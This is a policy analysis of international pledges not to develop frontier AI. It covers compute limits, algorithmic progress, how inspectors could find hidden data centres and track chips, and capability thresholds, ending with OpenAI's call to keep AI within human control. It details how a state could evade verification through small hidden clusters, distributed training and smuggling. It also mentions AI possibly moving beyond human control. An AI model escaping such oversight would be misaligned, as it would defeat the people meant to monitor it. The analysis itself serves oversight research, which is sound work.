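All these comparisons go out of date quickly because of algorithmic progress, the steady improvement in methods and data that lets developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

If that rate holds, a year from now a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will achieve what takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with today's methods. After three years the factor will be 27, so the same permitted run will match a run of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. In a little over five years it will match a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the state will have reached the 2026 frontier while keeping its pledge.

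DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used more than three times as much training compute as a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow. Two years of progress at this rate would cut the compute needed to train such a model by a factor of nine, to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A state that accepted this limit because it excluded models like V3 could by now lawfully build one.

The factor of three is uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out much of what developers gain in post-training. Aguirre cites a slower rate for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year, at which 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be worth about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years. Progress could also speed up. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the rate seems to depend on research funding and on how far AI can replace human labour. If each year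 brought two years' worth of progress at the old rate, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be worth more than 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> after three years, beyond the 2026 frontier.

An average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own. A jump like that could make a safe limit unsafe before the parties next met.

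How much this matters depends on what the other parties want from the pledge. The leaders benefit from better algorithms too, and they keep buying more chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so a state with a fixed limit would fall further behind every year. If the other parties only want to stop it from becoming a competitor, a fixed limit works and gets stricter with time. If they fear that its models could help someone make a biological weapon, a fixed limit only delays the danger, because those models will still reach the dangerous level as algorithms improve.

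### Reinforcement learning

The simple formula works best for pre-training, where the model trains on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the compute goes into producing attempts, including those the developer throws away.

Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters produces a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Producing the attempts takes 7.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the training takes only 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A rule that counted only the compute used to adjust weights would miss more than three quarters of the total. The European Commission uses a narrow count of this kind for ordinary general-purpose models, but to decide whether a model passes the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP trigger,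 it counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A pledge needs this broader count, though even that leaves out the training of the models that grade the attempts.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and capability. DeepSeek made R1, one of the first open-weight models to reason at length before answering, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Scher and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and R1's at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. These rounded figures suggest that DeepSeek made the model markedly better at mathematics and programming with about a third more compute.

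### Gains that involve no training

A state can get better results from a model without changing its weights. It can let the model reason for longer, have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, or connect it to a search engine and software for running code. None of this counts towards a limit on training. Scher and colleagues see the shift towards longer inference, which began with OpenAI's o-series of models in 2024, as an early sign that limits on training may come to matter less. Miotti lists new prompting techniques among the reasons his limits would have to come down.

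Aguirre is unusual in also limiting inference. He would cap any AI system at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A model of V3's size needs roughly 7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to produce a token, so at that speed it would produce more than a billion tokens a second. Such a cap would not affect any hospital or ministry. A pledge could set a much lower one, but a tight limit would restrict a state's ability to run good models, which is a large part of what it would expect in return for signing.

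These gains are limited by the compute they require for each new question. A developer trains a model only once, but a hundred attempts at a question take a hundred times as much compute as one. A state with few chips could not give all its citizens the improved service, but it could still devote a lot of compute to a handful of problems, possibly including the design of a weapon.

### Why drafters count compute anyway

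Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A breach of a capability limit may therefore not be provable until the model is finished. A training run's compute is known in advance because the developer has to choose the number of parameters and tokens before the run begins. Their draft requires parties to report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP beforehand, with an estimate of its size, so that other parties could object to an oversized run before it started.

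Aguirre adds a practical argument. Software is easy to copy and carry across borders, but large amounts of computing power are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, in his view much like enriched uranium. (How well inspectors could find a hidden run is a separate matter.)

The critics' main objection is that FLOP measure effort rather than danger. Aguirre concedes much of this. He calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and thinks that only quite a low limit would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. The EU's AI Office described training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Wouter Seinen, a partner at the firm, objects that the EU's test does not look technology-neutral. A compute limit would also miss the new kinds of AI that worry Scher and colleagues if those systems needed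 little compute.

A limit can also restrict harmless work. Training a large model that only forecasts the weather might take more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues address this with exceptions, and the EU applies its threshold only to general-purpose models.

Experience in the EU supports another complaint, that compute thresholds set in law tend to stay fixed. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A treaty among rivals would probably be harder to change than a rule that one institution administers.

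Critics are right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but a pledge by states outside the frontier doesn't need a very good one at the start. The measure only has to separate states that are competing at the frontier from states that aren't, and a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP leaves a roughly 300-fold gap between the two. An error of a factor of two or three in estimating capability from FLOP would hardly matter. Algorithmic progress erases that margin within about five years, and a good new method for reinforcement learning or inference could erase it sooner.

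### Limits that move

One remedy is to tie the limit to the frontier. A limit of one hundredth of the leaders' largest run would be about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a forecast that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is plausible by 2030. If that happened, the limit would rise to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, several times the size of a frontier run in 2026 and twice Aguirre's worldwide cap. Four more years of better algorithms would also let the state do more with the same compute.

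According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model poses "systemic risk" under EU law if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That threshold is fixed, and reaching it now takes about a thirtieth of the compute of a frontier run, so the presumption covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. Providers can contest the classification. A similar presumption would suit a pledge quite well, because it would put the burden on the state to show that a large model was harmless, rather than on the other parties to show that it was harmful. But someone would have to judge the state's evidence, and would still need to measure the model's capabilities to do so.

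The other remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider necessary to keep covering dangerous capabilities. To hold capability constant against a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years. That is below the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold that the European Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The falling limit would soon reach university projects and small firms, and each reduction would make breaches easier to hide. A model that a state trained legally in the first year would also be far above the limit in the third, so the text would have to specify whether the state could keep it.

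### Why MIRI would restrict research too

A fixed limit on compute becomes looser as algorithms improve, and a limit that keeps falling to compensate becomes intolerable, so Scher and colleagues also try to slow algorithmic progress. They argue that capability depends on both compute and algorithms, and that a treaty limiting only compute would let capability grow through better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, ordinary consumer computers could eventually train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

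The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. An international office would classify this research as controlled, which states must monitor, or prohibited, which parties could not fund, teach or publish. In any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers could use only methods from an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

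The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. Under *Restricted Research*, it restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The restrictions could cover a doctoral student's attempt to make a chatbot use less electricity.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they offer some precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996, which is less encouraging,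 since strong encryption is now in every phone. Algorithms are more like cryptography than bombs, because a short paper can describe a good idea and readers can try it at once.

The small number of key staff may help. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. A government could plausibly keep track of a few hundred people, but not of the millions with basic technical knowledge of AI, any of whom might find the next shortcut.

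For a state outside the frontier, these restrictions make sense only if the leading states accept them too. Most algorithmic progress happens in the leading laboratories, and much of it eventually spreads through papers, open-weight models and people changing jobs. If American and Chinese companies carried on as before, a pledging state could close all its machine-learning departments and the models trained with its 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would still become more capable each year. It would do serious harm to its science and education and gain very little safety. In a regime that binds only some states, the parties would do better to leave research unrestricted and revise the compute limit regularly.

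## How inspectors could check a compute limit

To enforce a compute limit, inspectors have to track chips, because they can't tell from a finished model how much compute was used to train it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: watching the data centres that a state has declared, following new chips from the factory to those data centres, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as a limit falls, because smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Inspectors can watch declared chips equally well under any limit, although a lower limit means more sites and higher costs. Of the eight proposals they compare, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

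### Finding hidden data centres

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre usually needs bulky outdoor equipment to remove it. The research group Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories.

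Smaller sites have less of this equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip, so that they can compare clusters of different chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but would need a large cooling plant, typically with cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 can fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

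Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four misses by one program don't show that smaller sites are impossible to find, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. Scher and colleagues similarly think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

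Even a large data centre can go undetected. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Electricity records can help if the utility cooperates. Looking only for constant loads above 10 megawatts narrows the search considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that, though inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary American businesses also have loads of that size.

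Sales records could also help inspectors find out who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (These seem to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller or unknown companies. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

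That guess could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a mistake corrected in April had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Inspectors also can't locate chips just by knowing who owns them. Epoch AI's map of sites covered 15 per cent of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten used it. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 per cent of computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, where companies publish a lot of information and local governments put permits online.

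All these figures assume that no state is trying to hide its computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if one is, inspectors can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Inspectors would then depend more on the builders, technicians and researchers a data centre needs, any of whom might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work, but can't say how well these would work. That depends largely on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

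### How long a hidden run would take

How much a missed site matters depends on what it could train before anyone found it. An H100 chip can perform almost 2,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed. At half its 8-bit speed, it performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues calculate training times for their own limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a limit ten times as high would take the same chips ten times as long to reach.

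| Limit (FLOP) | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |

Suppose satellites find every site with 10,000 H100s or more. A state with a slightly smaller site would need over three years to break a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, and somebody would probably notice or talk in that time. The same site could break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in little more than a day. Inspectors won't catch a one-day run in progress, so under a low limit they have to find the site before the chips start running. They may have time if the site is large, because data centres are built in stages over months or years. But a site with 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital from above, and it would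 break the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in 12 days.

Higher compute limits are easier to verify but forbid less. Inspectors could check a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with little investigation, but it would still allow a training run on the scale of the 2026 frontier. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would rule out far more models, but inspectors would probably miss a run that slightly exceeded it.

A low limit can still work despite this, because the other parties need to detect only significant breaches, and a run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would leave a state far from the frontier. A frontier run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 1,000 H100s nearly ten years and 10,000 H100s almost one. A pledge can therefore set its legal limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while inspectors concentrate on sites capable of runs a hundred times larger, which leaves them room for error.

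Algorithmic progress reduces that room. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then in three years a thousand H100s could train a model as capable as today's frontier models in about 130 days. If the parties lowered the limit to 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to keep pace, 100 H100s would pass it in a little over four days. Scher and colleagues likewise point out that, to verify the same capability limit, inspectors would have to watch clusters a third as large each year as the year before.

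Several small sites can also work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run through distributed training, in which separate data centres train one model over a network. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings.

### Limits on holding chips

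Breaches of a limit on chip holdings are easier for inspectors to prove. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the state has declared and opened to monitoring. If inspectors find 200 undeclared chips in a basement, they don't have to prove what the chips were used for, because an undeclared cluster of that size is already a breach.

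The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup>. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are working together, or are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. The draft also limits the cluster's total memory, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. It bars states from breaking up a large cluster to get below the threshold.

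Scher and colleagues admit that the rule would be challenging to enforce. They chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, but they think it might have to drop to eight. The threshold would certainly need revision if the training limit fell. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, would pass a limit of 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 27 days.

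Other proposals set the limit much higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for processing speeds from 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second and prohibit speeds above 10<sup>19</sup>, or about 100 and 10,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed. Aguirre would regulate speeds from 10<sup>18</sup>, or about 1,000 chips, and ban them from 10<sup>20</sup>. A speed limit reinforces a training limit by making a forbidden run slow. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, a developer would need more than three years to reach the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that *A Narrow Path* prohibits.

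A ban on clusters starting at 10,000 chips would apply at about the size where satellites become useful for detection. But a state with that many chips could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a day, so the ban is a poor way to enforce the low training limit that suits a non-development pledge. A duty to declare any cluster above 16, or perhaps 100, H100-equivalents is more useful for enforcing that limit, even if inspectors would miss some small clusters. Honest universities and companies would comply, so inspectors would only need to search for people who are deliberately breaking the rule.

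### Following chips into a country

Inspectors could track new chips more easily than they could find old ones, because few companies make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the specialized memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a modest number of plants could record most new chips before they were sold. The main exception is China's growing chip industry.

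Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track each chip from fabrication to its place in a declared data centre. Every state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a state could not write off chips and then secretly repair them.

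A state that is far from the frontier usually has no factory for AI chips, so it imports nearly all of them. Import records can therefore help inspectors, up to a point. At the 2025 price, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported only $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023, so a shipment of 1,000 H100s would have been nine times that month's total. By March 2025, the monthly figure had grown to $1.87 billion, and the same shipment would have been less than 2 per cent of it. Trade statistics can thus reveal a small hidden cluster in a country that imports few computers, but only large changes in a country that has become a data-centre hub.

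Inspectors can learn more from the trade records of both countries than from those of one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis that found China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling of chips that the United States had barred from sale to China. The American government had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Malaysia's trade minister had set up a task force to tighten the rules.

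The scale of that smuggling is the best evidence of how badly chip tracking can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the lowest figure is enough to supply 290 sites with 1,000 chips each. Epoch AI based its estimate on indictments and press investigations and had to guess how much smuggling never comes to light. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for diverted chips in six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

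China is a harder case than most pledging states would be. Its market is huge, and its law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States has barred from export, so dealers could operate quite openly. The export controls that smugglers faced also didn't track every chip to its final rack. But a government that intends to break its pledge controls its own customs office, so inspectors should give more weight to records from suppliers and transit countries than to its own.

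Small states also have the advantage of starting with few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can track new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when a state joins. A thorough inventory is realistic in a country with five data centres, if inspectors do it before the country buys fifty more. The inventory would not show what the country's companies do with chips they rent abroad.

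### Checking a declared data centre

Once a state has declared a site, inspectors can begin by comparing the chips in the racks with the serial numbers on the register, then put up cameras to check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this immediately. Inspectors would then know where the chips are, but little about how they are used.

A compute limit is hard to check because computing leaves no physical trace, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out. A visitor to a data centre can't tell from a chip what it did last month. But *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, in the same magazine, argues that inspectors who worked alongside the staff, questioned them and had access to digital records could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. The two articles disagree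 less than they seem to, because the first is about inspectors who visit and the second is about inspectors who stay. Constant presence has precedents, such as the two resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear power plant.

The next step is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator logs what each chip did and for how long, inspectors check the log, and the two sides work out whether enough computing time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 H100s running at half speed performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year. To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within that year, inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of the computing, or 99.7 per cent at a site with 10,000 H100s. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 68 per cent would be enough at the smaller site. The choice of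 limit therefore affects how much inspectors must account for at declared sites, as well as the search for hidden ones.

Inspectors can check the log against physical measurements. Power meters show how hard the chips are working, and the operator would have to explain a sudden peak during hours it had listed as idle. Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both sides would have to examine the taps beforehand, because a device that reads a company's internal traffic could also be used to steal its model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a workload if a determined state wanted to disguise it. They think the method would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so that they could learn what power readings each kind of work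 produces.

A log can be false even when its totals are right, so inspectors would also repeat some of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold. The developer keeps records of the training run, and inspectors later re-run selected parts to check whether each part leads from one snapshot to the next. A developer who had trained a different model would have trouble producing records that match the snapshots. Inspectors need far less computing power than the developer did because they repeat only parts of the run.

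The developer won't want to send its code and data to a rival's computers for the repetition, so Scher and Thiergart say it requires a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Cryptographic proofs of training could avoid some of this trouble by showing that a run took place as declared, without exposing the details. Koopmanschap and Barten find such proofs in four of the eight proposals they review, including a 2025 report on verification by Ben Harack and others at Oxford.

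### Telling training from inference

Most of these proposals would let a pledging state run models freely, so inspectors have to distinguish inference from training on the same chips. The most promising method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, a full update takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. Inspectors could therefore fit slow external cables to groups of, say, 128 chips. The cables could carry the model's answers but would make it impractical for many groups to train a model together.

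Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It does need inspectors on site to make sure nobody swaps the cables. A group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself, and at the speed assumed above would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three months. Under a limit that low, the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check them in other ways.

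Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because chips that generate a model's practice attempts might look to an inspector like chips that answer customers' questions. New distributed training methods that exchange less data would also weaken the test. In March 2026, MIRI still described such indirect methods as hard to make robust against an adversary, given likely advances in algorithms and distributed training.

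### What inspectors could use today

Inspectors could start now with site visits, chip counts, cameras, sales records, interviews and satellite images. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology. Slow cables could probably follow fairly soon. When Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey in November 2024, most of the other methods in it needed years of research, including secure chips that report their own location and data centres that rival states could both trust. They thought engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips.

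Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that building good monitoring into chips would take two to five years. Writing in 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, could think of a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research and testing is done. Interest in this work has grown since. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

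Much of this research concerns larger projects than the ones a pledge would forbid. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 1,000 H100s only 12 days, which is outside that range. Inspectors in a pledging state would have to rely more on resident staff and on complete records of a small number of chips. This may suit a country with few data centres better than elaborate hardware would.

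If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is being used for, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the state to switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This protects the other parties even though today's inspection methods are crude. But the pledging state could lose access to models that its hospitals and ministries use every day, if those models run on that cluster.

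## Limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold limits what a finished model can do. Testers who have the model can examine its abilities directly, but they can't see how much computing went into making it. Drafters can define the threshold with a general label like "superintelligence", a list of dangerous abilities, or a maximum test score. They can also limit the length of the tasks a model can complete, or require a state's models to stay some distance behind the world's best.

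### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Scher and colleagues first describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Their treaty text defines it more narrowly, as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Miotti defines it as AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains", such as social skills, strategic thinking and scientific research. Miotti would also ban human-level AI, meaning AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks".

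These definitions cover different AIs. An AI that surpassed every lawyer, doctor and mathematician but had no way of killing everyone would count as a superintelligence under Miotti's definition but not under MIRI's treaty text. An AI that was superhuman only at planning and designing viruses might meet MIRI's definition but not Miotti's.

An inspector could not use MIRI's definition, since nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. The definition is also far too high a threshold for a non-development pledge, because a state could train a model as good as any on sale today and still fall well short of it.

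Miotti's wording is at least partly testable, because inspectors can set a model and a group of people the same tasks. But it doesn't list the domains, define how many of them make "most", or specify whether the model has to beat an average adult or the best specialist. A government could argue that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, in which case Miotti's ban would cover a product that anyone can subscribe to. Another government could point to jobs that Astra can't do and conclude the opposite. Miotti relies on compute as a proxy for the working limits, and leaves measures such as benchmark scores to any extra rules that states adopt at home.

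American politics has since made the word "superintelligence" even less useful. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term US law's existing definition of AI. That definition is broad enough to include software that recommends films. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a better one for Congress.

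Before the signing, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that specialists had used the term "super intelligence" for something else. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in early December some agencies were still writing "AI" and the meaning of the new term was still causing confusion. A treaty that renounced "super intelligence" without defining it could therefore commit the United States to giving up all AI, or only a machine that nobody has built.

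### Abilities, scores, task lengths and distance

A list of dangerous abilities is more concrete. It might include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computers without human help. AI companies already use thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after announcing this result. A pledge with the same threshold would forbid the model, whereas a company's threshold calls for precautions.

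Inspectors could check a limit on dangerous abilities by giving a model hacking problems in a sealed network. Biology is harder to test, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains information that the testers would not want to spread. The limit also covers only the abilities it lists. A state could train a frontier model on mathematics, engineering and military planning, keep virology and hacking out of the training data, and still comply fully. It could add the missing subjects later in a short round of fine-tuning. This kind of limit is therefore more useful to parties that fear a particular weapon than to parties that fear a new competitor.

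A limit on scores covers general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. A pledge could forbid any model that scores above, say, 140. This is the easiest capability threshold to apply, since inspectors only have to run the tests and calculate the score.

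A limit on task length is easier to explain to a parliament. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The evaluation group METR popularized this measure. Under an eight-hour limit, a state could not develop models that reliably do a day's work unaided. But most of the tasks in such tests involve software, so the results could understate the ability of a model built for another field. Long limits are also expensive to check, because testing month-long tasks requires paying skilled people to spend a month on each one.

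Finally, a pledge could require a state's models to stay a fixed distance behind the leaders, for example by forbidding any model that beats the best published model of two years earlier. Inspectors could check this by running the same tests on both models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest Chinese company is about six months behind the United States, and that the next closest country is probably a couple of years behind. A two-year lag would therefore restrict most states little at first. Like a relative compute limit, though, the capability limit would rise as the frontier advances.

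The rule would have to refer to published models because the best ones may be secret. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above the best Claude model on sale.

### Why measure capability at all

The other parties to a pledge worry about what a state's models could do, which training compute measures only indirectly. A capability limit also doesn't loosen as training takes less compute. A limit on test scores that ruled out DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 would still rule out an equally capable model today, however little compute it took to train. The limit would cover gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning, provided the testers let the model reason for as long as its owner would.

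Recent disclosures about training compute strengthen this argument, because they would not require anyone to revise a capability limit. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and often far less. The round figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a frontier run is too high for these models. If a frontier model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> leaves a hundredfold gap, and a threefold gain in efficiency each year would close it in a little over four years. California's duties for frontier developers, which start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, might not apply to such a model, depending on how much of its later training counts.

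### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

The best-known recent proposal for a capability limit comes from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to the limit. On 30 November 2026, the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

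Altman and Brockman argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its makers gave it exactly the right goals. The first threshold would therefore depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold is, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they also leave out governments.

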